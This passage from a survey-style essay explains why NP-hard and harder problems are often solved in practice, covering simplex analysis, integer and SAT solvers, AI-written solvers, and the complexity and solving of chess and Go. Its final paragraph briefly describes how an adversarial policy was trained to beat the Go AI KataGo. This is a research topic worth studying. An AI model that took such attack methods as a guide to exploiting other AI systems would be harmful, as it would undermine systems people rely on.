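Roughgarden's programme of analysis beyond the worst case is meant to close such gaps between theory and practice. Theorists describe what real inputs have in common, such as the stability of the clustering instances mentioned earlier, then prove guarantees for inputs of that kind. They aim to predict how well algorithms will do, choose between them and design better ones. The simplex method has been the leading test case.

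In the 1970s and 1980s theorists proved that the simplex method takes polynomial time on average when the linear program is random. This didn't settle much, because real linear programs have a great deal of structure and random ones have almost none. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a compromise:

1. An adversary chooses any linear program, scaled so that the numbers in each constraint are no larger than about 1.
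2. Random noise changes every number in the constraints independently. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. The smoothed running time is the expected number of steps on the noisy program, for the worst choice the adversary could have made.

If σ is close to zero, the analysis is worst-case, and if σ is very large, the noise outweighs the adversary's input and the analysis is average-case. The interesting values are small but not tiny. On a Klee-Minty cube with 50 variables, the first step improves the objective by only about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, and noise of even one part in a million is far larger than that.

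Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed running time. Their pivot rule starts at a corner that is best for a different objective, gradually changes that objective into the real one, and follows the best corner as it moves. This path follows the outline of the shadow that the region casts on a plane, so it has at most as many steps as the shadow has corners, and noise in the input keeps that number small on average.

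Their original bound was polynomial but enormous. With d variables and n constraints, it was proportional to n⁸⁶d⁵⁵/σ³⁰, and for ten constraints n⁸⁶ alone exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Later work brought it down:

| Result | Bound on steps, up to a constant | Increase if the noise is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng, 2001 | σ⁻³⁰ d⁵⁵ n⁸⁶ | 10⁶⁰ times |
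| Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2023 | σ^(−3/2) d^(13/4) (log n)^(7/4) | 1,000 times |
| Bach and Huiberts, 2025 | σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) | 10 times |

Bach and Huiberts improved the bound by having the algorithm choose its starting objective at random, whereas earlier proofs relied only on the noise in the data. They also constructed noisy linear programs on which every pivot rule needs a number of steps that grows with σ^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so no simplex method can depend much less on the noise than theirs does. The dependence on d may still be improvable. Huiberts told Quanta Magazine that proving a bound proportional to the number of constraints, which would be closer to what users observe, would need a completely new strategy.

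### Objections to the noise

Heiko Röglin, a computer scientist at Bonn, told Quanta Magazine that Bach and Huiberts's proof was the first really convincing explanation of the method's speed. Bach and Huiberts were less satisfied. Six months after the proof, they and two co-authors published a critique of smoothed analysis, *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025).

Their most damaging objection is that smoothed analysis adds noise to every coefficient, including the zeros. In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are non-zero, because each constraint involves only a few variables. Spielman and Teng had suggested adding noise only to the non-zero coefficients. But changing each 1/4 in the Klee-Minty cube a little leaves the exponential path in place, because the proof works for any squashing factors below 1/2, even unequal ones.

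Bach and colleagues also point out that more noise gives a better guarantee, which suggests that users should round their data. But solver manuals advise users to supply as many digits as possible, because rounding tends to make solvers slower and less reliable. The numbers in a real constraint also depend on one another. In one standard test problem, independent changes of 0.1% to the odd-looking coefficients of a constraint made the original solution miss the required total by 150% on average.

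Their alternative, "by-the-book" analysis, covers the software as well as the data. They read the source code of two open solvers and the manuals of two commercial ones, and talked to developers. Solvers do arithmetic with about 16 digits, so they accept answers that break a constraint by up to roughly a millionth. They also use this leeway to run faster, by loosening the limits by tiny random amounts before or during the walk. Developers knew that this helped but had no theory of why. The noise changes the limits (the 50 and 20 in the furniture example) but not the coefficients, so coefficients that are zero stay zero.

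Under these assumptions, Bach and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps is polynomial. Apart from logarithmic factors, it grows as d^(3/2) times the square root of M/η, where M is the average width of the region and η is the size of the software's noise. Both can be measured, and for most of the benchmark problems they tested, the region was narrower on average than a cube with sides of length 1. Their analysis matches real solvers better than smoothed analysis does, but it isn't a full explanation. With η around a millionth, the square root alone contributes a factor of about a thousand, far more steps than users see. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and the shadow-following pivot rule, whereas commercial solvers generally use other rules.

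Other theorists look for an explanation in the shape of the feasible region. For example, they have proved polynomial bounds for some simplex methods when every corner has coordinates of 0 or 1, without assuming any noise.

### Branch and bound

Linear programming becomes NP-hard when the variables must be whole numbers, because any 3-SAT problem can be written as an integer program. Each variable is restricted to 0 or 1, and a clause such as "x or not-y or z" becomes the constraint x + (1 − y) + z ≥ 1. A fast method for solving integer programs would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

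Solvers begin with the linear relaxation, which is the same problem without the whole-number requirement. Suppose the furniture company has 14 working days, an armoire takes 5 days and a bed takes 3, with profits of 3 and 2 as before. The relaxation recommends 4⅔ beds. Rounding down to 4 beds gives a profit of 8, but one armoire and three beds would earn 9. To find this plan, the solver splits the problem into one half with at most 4 beds and another with at least 5. It solves the relaxation of each half and splits again wherever the answer is still fractional:

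| Extra limits | Best fractional plan | Upper bound on profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 armoires, 4⅔ beds | 9.33 |
| At least 5 beds | Impossible | |
| At most 4 beds | 0.4 armoires, 4 beds | 9.2 |
| At most 4 beds, at least 1 armoire | 1 armoire, 3 beds | 9 |
| At most 4 beds, no armoires | 0 armoires, 4 beds | 8 |

In branch and bound, once the solver has the plan worth 9, it can discard any part of the problem whose bound is 9 or less.

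The number of parts, or nodes, can double with each variable. In 1974 Robert Jeroslow gave a simple example in which 101 variables must each be 0 or 1 and twice their sum must equal 101. This is impossible, since twice a whole number is even. But the relaxation still has a solution, with a sum of 50½, until the solver has fixed 51 variables at the same value. Plain branch and bound must therefore examine more than 2⁵⁰ nodes to prove that the original problem has no solution. A solver that first divides the equation by two can prove this immediately, because whole numbers cannot add up to 50½.

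Modern solvers apply many such simplifications before they branch. They also add cutting planes, as Concorde does for tours, and run heuristics to find good plans early. Their running times are still erratic. Koch, Berthold and colleagues note in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) that listing the same constraints in a different order can change the running time by an arbitrarily large factor on some instances.

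### Gains from algorithms and from hardware

Koch and colleagues ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same computer, so that any difference came from the software. For each instance, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. On instances that both could solve within a day, the new software was about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs. They also found that the same old software ran about 20 times faster on a modern desktop machine than on a Pentium III. Together, the software and hardware improvements give a speedup of about 180 times for linear programs and about 1,000 times for mixed-integer programs.

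The averages leave out the instances that only the new solvers could solve. Of the 240 instances in the 2017 benchmark set of MIPLIB, a public library of mixed-integer programs, there were 149 that no old solver could solve within 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on them. Faster hardware could hardly have achieved this. Across all the test sets, the old solvers finished only 14 instances in between two and 24 hours, so a machine twelve times as fast would have let them solve only about 14 more within two hours. Much of the improvement comes from needing fewer nodes, with the count on one instance falling from 16,768 to 1.

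Some choices in this comparison favour the new solvers. Their developers had tuned them on these benchmarks, and Koch and colleagues excluded instances that the new solvers could not solve within six hours. Koch and colleagues could also get any speedup factor from 37 to 8,125 on the same benchmark by varying the time limit and the penalty for exceeding it.

This may help explain why other estimates are so much higher. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, on fixed hardware, solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on 1,892 mixed-integer programs. That is a total speedup of nearly 700,000-fold, whereas the 50-fold gain equals 22% a year. The higher estimate includes instances that early solvers never finished, and it covers the 1990s, when a single release of the commercial solver CPLEX brought an almost tenfold speedup, largely through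 cutting planes.

Linear programming software has improved more through engineering than through theory. One instance with 29 million variables took 139 days when it was first solved in 2009, and 16.5 hours about a decade later on a larger machine. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) tested several solvers that do, along with the commercial solver Gurobi, on 18 large relaxations. The best of the graphics-processor solvers solved 17 within five hours, and Gurobi solved 14. Neither approach was faster on every instance. One instance took 3 seconds on the graphics processor and 31 minutes with Gurobi, while another took three and a half hours on the graphics processor and 7 minutes with Gurobi.

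### Instances that remain unsolved

MIPLIB calls an instance easy if a standard solver finishes it within an hour on an ordinary desktop computer, hard if solving it has taken more than that, and open if nobody has reported solving it. Judging by the length of MIPLIB's published lists, about 31% of the full collection was open in November 2018 and about 21% in January 2026. The collection includes difficult problems by design, so the share among everyday industrial problems is probably much lower. The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. MIPLIB lists one instance with 3,243 variables as open and another with 420,434 as easy.

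The choice of solver also matters a good deal. On the 240 benchmark instances, which MIPLIB's compilers chose partly because existing solvers could handle them, the commercial solver COPT solved 91% in a November 2025 test. The free solvers HiGHS and SCIP solved 65% and 55%, according to *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*. These public comparisons no longer include CPLEX and Xpress, which left after a dispute in 2018, or Gurobi, which withdrew in 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*.

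AI agents have recently made progress on the open instances. In *Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent running GPT-5.5 up to 12 hours on a desktop-class computer for each of 60 open MIPLIB instances. The agent wrote and tested its own search programs, using a framework that kept track of untried ideas and earlier code. It beat the best known solution, or found the first one, on 31 instances. The same agent without the framework succeeded on 29, so most of the success came from the model. All of these instances can remain open, because finding a better solution doesn't prove that it is optimal.

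## Boolean satisfiability

The Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause in a formula true. It generalises 3-SAT by allowing clauses to have any number of terms. Integer programming solvers can handle such formulas, but programs built for logic are usually far faster.

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) says that modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses, even though SAT is NP-complete. The same solvers can fail on formulas with a few hundred variables, and theorists have only partly explained the difference.

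### Turning engineering questions into clauses

Suppose an engineer has redesigned the circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers and wants to check that it still gives the same results as the old one. Testing all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. Instead, the engineer can describe both circuits in clauses. An AND gate with inputs x and y and output g needs three: "not-g or x", "not-g or y" and "g or not-x or not-y". After doing this for every gate, the engineer gives both circuits the same inputs and adds clauses requiring at least one output to differ. Any satisfying assignment includes an input for which the two circuits give different results. If no satisfying assignment exists, the circuits are equivalent.

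Software checkers work in a similar way. CBMC, a tool for programs written in C, copies out the body of each loop a fixed number of times and represents the bits of the program's data as Boolean variables. It then checks whether any input breaks a stated rule, such as never reading past the end of an array. If it finds no such input, that rules out errors only up to that number of loop rounds.

In planning, a variable might mean "truck 2 is in Lyon at step 5", and the clauses describe what each action requires and changes. The solver looks for a plan with a given number of steps, and if there is none, the planner allows one more step and tries again.

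### Conflict-driven clause learning

The classic method, which Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published in 1962, guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and undoes its latest guess when it reaches a contradiction. In the 1990s João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah built a solver that also recorded the reason for each contradiction as a new clause. Almost all leading solvers now use this approach, called conflict-driven clause learning.

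Take a formula with five variables and five clauses:

1. not-c or d
2. not-a or not-d or e
3. not-a or not-d or not-e
4. not-b or c or d
5. b or e

The solver alternates between guessing a variable's value and propagating the consequences. When all but one of a clause's terms are false, the remaining term must be true.

| Action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | a is true | |
| Guess | b is true | |
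| Guess | c is true | |
| Propagate | d is true | Clause 1 |
| Propagate | e is true | Clause 2 |
| Conflict | | Every term in clause 3 is false |

The solver traces the conflict backwards. Clause 3 fails because a, d and e are all true, and clause 2 made e true because a and d were. So a and d cannot both be true, and the solver adds the clause "not-a or not-d". It derives this clause by resolution, which combines two clauses and drops a variable, here e, that is negated in only one of them. The solver stops tracing here because only one term in the new clause, not-d, depends on the latest guess.

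The other term depends on the first guess, so the solver jumps straight back to that guess, keeping a but undoing b and c. The new clause makes d false. Clause 1 then makes c false, clause 4 makes b false and clause 5 makes e true, which satisfies the whole formula without another guess. The 1962 method would have undone only the guess about c. With b still true and c false, clause 4 would have made d true again, causing the same conflict over e. In a large formula, a solver that doesn't learn can repeat a conflict like this millions of times.

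If a conflict occurs when there are no guesses left to undo, the formula has no solution, and the record of resolution steps proves it. Much of the solvers' speed comes from other techniques. Chaff, a solver from 2001, favoured variables that had appeared in recent conflicts and tracked only two terms per clause, so it didn't have to reread every clause after each change. Solvers also restart often, keeping the clauses they have learned except those that seem unlikely to be useful, which they delete.

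### Results on competition formulas

The SAT Competition tests solvers on formulas from engineering, mathematics and other sources. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists 400 formulas and 26 sequential solvers for that year's main track. The 2026 results come from *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a post by the Karlsruhe research group that develops the parallel solver Mallob.

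| Year and track | Winner | Time limit per formula | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, sequential | AE-Kissat-MAB | 5,000 seconds | 327 |
| 2025, parallel | MallobSat | 1,000 seconds | 337 |
| 2026, sequential | satsuma-iter+kissat | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| 2026, 32 cores | mallob-quick | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| 2026, 800 cores | mallob-quick (only qualified entrant) | 200 seconds | 301 |

The two years used different formulas, so the lower numbers for 2026 don't mean that solvers got worse. In 2025 the sequential winner solved 82% of the formulas. The competition's score is the average running time, with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. The winner's score of 2,265 seconds implies that it averaged about nine minutes per solved formula. The 800-core version of Mallob had five times as much total processor time per formula as the 32-core version and solved one more formula,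 so the extra hardware mostly increased speed.

These percentages probably understate how well solvers do in everyday use, because formulas that any solver finishes in a second are common in industry but of little use in a contest. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the 2026 contest planned to use 300 to 600 formulas, and each main-track team had to supply 20 new ones. The competition's rules required at least ten of the 20 to be too hard for MiniSat, an older solver, to finish in a minute, but easy enough for the team's own solver to finish in an hour.

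SAT solvers have improved steadily on fixed hardware. Armin Biere, the lead developer of the solver Kissat, reran past competition winners on the formulas from the 2022 competition. The 2016 winner solved 237 of them, and a 2021 winner solved 284.

### Solvers written or tuned by AI

The 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, was a version of Kissat that its developers had optimised with the help of a language model. It solved 173 satisfiable formulas, compared with 163 for the runner-up, Kissat-public. However, it solved four fewer unsatisfiable formulas than Kissat-public.

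In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents much more freedom. Over 70 rounds, one Claude model planned changes to five solvers from 2024 and another wrote the code. After each round, the agents received results on the 2024 competition formulas. The three best resulting solvers then solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 formulas, which the agents had not seen. AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 on the same computers, slightly more than its official total.

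*Competition Tracks* shows that in 2026 AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers had their own awards and could not win the regular prizes. Green and colleagues report that a general solver they built from more than a hundred AI-written programs won the 2026 "SAT track". They apparently meant the ranking for satisfiable formulas, since satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track overall.

*AutoSAT*, published in July 2026, called it impractical to have a language model write a complete clause-learning solver from scratch. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) had worked around this difficulty by starting from a solver divided into simpler modules, which the model could change one at a time. Green and colleagues avoided it by asking for narrower programs. They took 189 families of formulas from past competitions, with each family drawn from a single source,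 and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new solver for each family. They showed the agent 80% of the formulas and kept the other 20% for testing.

A specialist solver took an hour and a half to build and cost $37 on average. Green and colleagues compared each specialist with whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on the formulas the agent saw. By the competition's scoring method, the specialists were 12 times better on average, or five times better when the score included the time to check their answers. They beat the competition winners on 121 of the 189 families. On one family the specialist was about 10,000 times worse, because the test set included a formula with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered, and the agent had seen none like it.

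Users can check these solvers' answers without trusting their code. A computer can check a satisfying assignment by substituting it into the formula, and it can check a proof of unsatisfiability with a small program that has been proved correct. For one family, though, the specialist's proofs took so long to check that its 917-fold speed advantage became a nearly fourfold disadvantage once checking time was included.

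The specialists did less well inside real tools. Green and colleagues tried them in five systems on new tasks. With proof checking included, the specialists beat the existing software only in the two systems that compare circuits, and in one of those the specialist could handle only eight of the 16 new cases. In CBMC, the specialist was about nine times slower on the tasks that both could finish. These comparisons favored the existing software, because it did not check its proofs.

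### Random 3-SAT

Random formulas are a much harder test for their size. Each clause of a random 3-SAT formula contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque varied the number of clauses per variable and measured how long a solver took. Formulas with few clauses have many solutions, so the solver soon finds one, while very many clauses soon lead it to contradictions. The time peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable, close to where half of the formulas had solutions. Physicists later calculated that large formulas change from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at about 4.27.

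Any particular assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. This average falls below one when m/n exceeds about 5.19, which gives an upper limit on the threshold. The true threshold is lower because a small share of formulas have very many solutions, which raises the average.

Near the threshold, proving that a formula has no solution is already very slow with several hundred variables. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that the resolution proofs for such formulas almost certainly grow exponentially with n. The growth is slower when there are more clauses per variable, which is why the difficulty falls again beyond the peak. Finding a solution when one exists can be much easier. A heuristic from physics called survey propagation has solved formulas with a million variables at 4.2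 clauses per variable. (Formulas that someone has built around a hidden solution are a separate case.)

The threshold predicts difficulty well for this distribution, but the ratio of clauses to variables is a poor predictor of running time for formulas from industry.

### Pigeonhole formulas

Under the pigeonhole principle, n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a hole to themselves if there are only n holes. The SAT formula for it has a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, a clause for each pigeon requiring it to be in some hole, and a clause for each hole and pair of pigeons forbidding the two from sharing that hole. With 11 pigeons and ten holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses.

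In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes, is exponentially long in n. A clause-learning solver produces a resolution proof whenever it shows that a formula is unsatisfiable, so it must take at least as many steps as the shortest such proof, however good its guesses are. Haken's theorem does not rest on any conjecture, so the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 did not affect it.

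A solver can avoid the limit by switching to cutting-plane arguments, like those in integer programming. Suppose p, q and r are 1 if the first, second and third pigeons are in a certain hole, and 0 otherwise. The pairwise rules are then p + q ≤ 1, p + r ≤ 1 and q + r ≤ 1. Adding them and dividing by two gives p + q + r ≤ 1½, and since the total must be a whole number, it is at most 1. Extending this to all the pigeons shows that each hole contains at most one. The n holes therefore contain at most n pigeons, which contradicts the requirement that all n + 1 have a hole. The length of this proof grows only polynomially with n.

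A solver can also use symmetry. Since the pigeons are interchangeable, it need not try every way of swapping them. The tool Satsuma, which was part of the 2026 winner, adds clauses that rule out this repetition. One of Green and colleagues' AI-written solvers used the counting approach. It recognised formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved that there were more rooks than the rows could hold.

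Formulas about whether totals are odd or even pose the same problem. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that some of them need exponentially long resolution proofs, although eliminating variables from linear equations solves them in polynomial time. That method is useless for most other formulas, so a general solver must detect when to use it.

### Why industrial formulas are easier

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, has argued for years that worst-case complexity theory doesn't explain the success of SAT solvers. In 2010 he called for a broader theory that would explain both why SAT is hard and why it is often easy. Researchers have proposed several properties of formulas that might provide such an explanation. To be satisfactory, it would need a property that is common in industrial formulas and guarantees a short running time.

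A formula can be represented as a network in which variables that share a clause are linked, and treewidth measures how far this network is from being a tree. An algorithm can solve a formula of treewidth w in time roughly proportional to 2ʷ times the formula's size. That bound is guaranteed, but industrial formulas often have estimated treewidths in the hundreds, and even 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take far too long.

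A backdoor is a small set of variables whose values, once set, make the rest of the formula easy to solve. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman found a backdoor of 12 variables in a planning formula with 6,783 variables, and 12 variables can be set in only 4,096 ways. But this was a weak backdoor, which means at least one of those settings leads easily to a solution. In a strong backdoor, every setting leaves a formula that is easy to solve. In 2005 Philip Kilby and colleagues tested both kinds with a solver that did not learn clauses. Running time rose with the size of the smallest strong backdoor but showed no relation to the size of weak ones. Even a small strong backdoor helps only if the solver finds it, and finding the smallest is a hard problem.

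Industrial formulas commonly have community structure, meaning that their variables form clusters with many links inside them and few between them. Zack Newsham, Vijay Ganesh and colleagues reported in 2014 that community structure predicted running time better than the numbers of variables and clauses did. Two years later, Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia showed that this was only a correlation. Adding many separate, easy clusters to a hard formula improves its community structure without making it any easier. They also proved that many random formulas generated with strong communities still require exponentially long resolution proofs.

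In 2017 Edward Zulkoski, Ganesh and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing these properties on nearly 7,000 industrial and crafted formulas. Each property correlated only weakly with the running time of a clause-learning solver, though some combinations predicted it much better. In 2021 Chunxiao Li and colleagues predicted running time well from hierarchical community structure, which measures clusters within clusters. They also concluded that no property proposed so far both predicted running time well and came with a mathematical guarantee for a large share of industrial formulas.

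Short proofs have the closest logical connection to running time. An unsatisfiable formula that a clause-learning solver finishes quickly must have a short resolution proof, but having a short proof does not guarantee that the solver will finish quickly. In 2019 Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that finding a resolution proof even roughly as short as the shortest one is NP-hard. In 2020 Marc Vinyals constructed formulas that have short proofs but take clause-learning solvers exponential time under several common rules for choosing the next guess.

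In 2012, Matti Järvisalo, Arie Matsliah, Jakob Nordström and Stanislav Živný ran solvers on formulas that all had short proofs made of short clauses, but differed in how many clauses a solver had to keep in memory at once. The solvers tended to take longer on formulas that required more memory, and neither the length of the proofs nor the size of their clauses could explain the difference.

Atserias, Johannes Fichte and Marc Thurley proved that if a formula with n variables can be shown to be unsatisfiable using only clauses of up to k terms, a partly random clause-learning solver will very probably finish after about n²ᵏ⁺² conflicts. For n = 1,000 and k = 3, that is 10²⁴ conflicts, far more than any solver could get through.

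The AI-written specialist solvers suggest that a single property may not be enough. Green and colleagues counted at least 40 strategies among them. About 41% recovered a graph from the clauses, 39% a circuit and 28% a counting rule, and most combined several methods. How an engineer writes a problem down also affects its difficulty. General solvers were faster when counting rules took up fewer clauses, but the specialists gained nothing from the shorter versions. For one set of problems, specialists were fastest and general solvers slowest with the longest, plainest version.

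## Chess and Go

Anyone can quickly check a proposed tour or a satisfying assignment. A claim that White can win from a given chess position is much harder to check, because White needs an answer to every possible reply, at every turn until the game ends. On boards of unlimited size, this makes chess and Go at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and probably much harder. Yet a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016. The hardness theorems are about perfect play, and neither computer played perfectly.

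### Theorems about boards of any size

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position in n × n chess is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved in exponential time. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this result, unlike most of those in earlier sections, doesn't depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

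In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. They capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it, and score by the area they control. Captures could otherwise repeat forever, so every version has a "ko" rule against repetition. The basic rule forbids an immediate recapture that restores the previous position, while "superko" forbids restoring any earlier position of the whole board.

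| Game on an n × n board | Rules assumed | Difficulty of finding the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | No limit on the number of moves | EXPTIME-complete |
| Chess | A limit that is polynomial in n | PSPACE-complete |
| Go | Japanese ko rule | EXPTIME-complete |
| Go | Superko | At least as hard as PSPACE, exact class open |
| Checkers | No limit on moves between captures | EXPTIME-complete |
| Othello | Standard | PSPACE-complete |

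PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and nobody has proved that it differs from P. Most of these results appear in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey by Erik Demaine and Robert Hearn, and the result for chess with a move limit is in *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (2020).

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's version of chess has one king on each side, while the numbers of queens, rooks, bishops and pawns grow with the board. According to *Regular Boardgames* (2017), the proof involves no castling or en passant, and Black's best result is a draw by repetition. Tournament chess lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The version that provably needs exponential time omits this rule, which would limit games on larger boards to a polynomial number of moves.

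These theorems don't apply directly to real chess and Go, whose boards have a fixed size of 64 squares and 361 points. In principle, a program could play perfectly by looking up each move in a table that lists the best move for every position. For Go, the table would need up to 10¹⁷² entries, since each point can be empty, black or white. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, a list kept by the computer scientist David Eppstein, suggests that the theorems give some reason to think the original games are hard too, but only in a "less well-defined sense".

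### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Traditional chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and score the positions they reach with a formula written by experts, based on things like the value of the remaining pieces. With 35 legal moves per turn, there are 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, possible sequences of four moves by each side. Alpha-beta search skips most of them. Once it finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it ignores the other replies to that move. If it always tries the best move first, it needs to score only about three million positions.

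DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the formula with a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then decides which moves to examine further. It repeatedly walks down the tree of possible games from the current position, choosing at each step the move with the highest value of

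Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average value found after that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c sets how much the search explores. With c = 1 and N = 100, the numbers might be:

| Move | P | n | Q | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
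| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The search tries B next, although A has looked better so far. When it reaches a position it hasn't seen before, the network evaluates that position, and the search updates the averages for every move on the path. Promising moves therefore get most of the search. The number of these walks per move, usually called visits, measures how much the program searches.

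AlphaZero trained only on games against itself, starting from random play. After each game, training moved the network's position values closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the share of search visits each move had received. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and a better network then improves the next search.

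### Playing strength

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then a champion chess program. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Chess programmers complained about the conditions, including a fixed minute per move. A later paper, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), describes a longer match with normal time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. It searched 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's roughly 60 million. AlphaZero did far more arithmetic per position and ran on specialised chips, so it saved much less computation than the thousandfold difference in positions suggests. Full training took about nine hours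 for chess and 13 days for Go, with thousands of chips generating games.

Stockfish's developers later combined the two approaches. In 2020 they added a neural network small enough to run on millions of positions a second inside an alpha-beta search, and in 2023 they removed the hand-written formula. In Go, the strongest open-source program is KataGo, which trains much as AlphaZero did. It plays at a superhuman level with as few as 64 visits per move, according to Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

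### Winning and playing perfectly

*Complexity no Bar to AI* cites chess and Go as hard tasks at which computers have already succeeded, but they have succeeded only in beating people. A program can play to win and still make many moves that are not the best. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) used KataGo to judge the moves of other Go programs and of human professionals. Over whole games, the programs had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for the professionals. But most of the programs' errors came when the game was already decided. A program that maximises its chance of winning will give up points when it is far ahead, and a losing program may attempt hopeless invasions. In positions where either side could still win, the programs' error rate was 2.1%, less than half that of the professionals. Using KataGo as the judge may favour programs built like it.

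Testing directly for perfect play requires a game whose best moves are known. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) used a game in which each position can be assigned a number, and a player who always leaves the opponent a position numbered zero is certain to win. AlphaZero found the correct move on every winning turn of the recorded games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, but it matched the perfect move only 60.9% of the time on a 9 × 10 board and 47.4% on a 10 × 11 board. It typically made its first mistake at its first opportunity to win, and it became consistently accurate only near the end, when little of the board was left.

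### What it costs to solve a game

A game is weakly solved when someone has proved the result of perfect play from the starting position and has a practical strategy for achieving it. Strongly solving a game means doing this for every position. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007 and found that perfect play leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. According to Schaeffer's account in Rubery's *Mark Rubery Chess*, dozens of computers worked almost continuously from 1989, except between 1997 and 2001.

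Othello has about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it too is a draw, in three stages:

1. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, treating mirror images as the same, and estimated the result of each.
2. From these, Takizawa chose 2,587 that would be enough to prove a draw if the estimates were right. So few can suffice because a proof that one side can at least draw needs just one good move for that side on each turn, along with every possible reply.
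3. Takizawa broke these down into about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and a modified version of the Othello program Edax solved them.

The search covered about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. At the speed Takizawa gives for Edax, a single 3 GHz processor core would need roughly 1,300 years to search that many. Much of the work went into positions where one side was clearly ahead. A player would treat these as won, but a proof has to cover them. The resulting program never loses from the starting position, though it won't necessarily take advantage of an opponent's blunder. Another program beat the human world champion in 1997, 26 years before the proof.

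Takizawa suggests chess as the next game to solve but thinks it might need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. Go is much further from being solved. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved the 5 × 5 board in 16 minutes, compared with more than five hours for the previous best program. Exact solutions still exist only for boards of up to 30 points. The result of perfect play also depends on the rules. On a 4 × 7 board, Black can win by 28 points under the basic ko rule but by only 12 under superko.

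Perfect play can also require moves that look absurd. Go players almost never fill in their own "eye", an enclosed empty point that helps keep a group safe from capture. When Kharma and Schintke saved time by having their solver skip most eye-filling moves, it could not prove Black's win on a 1 × 12 board with a particular scoring handicap. The full search found a winning line in which Black fills an eye and loses three stones. This sacrifice helps Black because it changes which positions the superko rule later forbids.

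### Beating KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and then against versions that searched more. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

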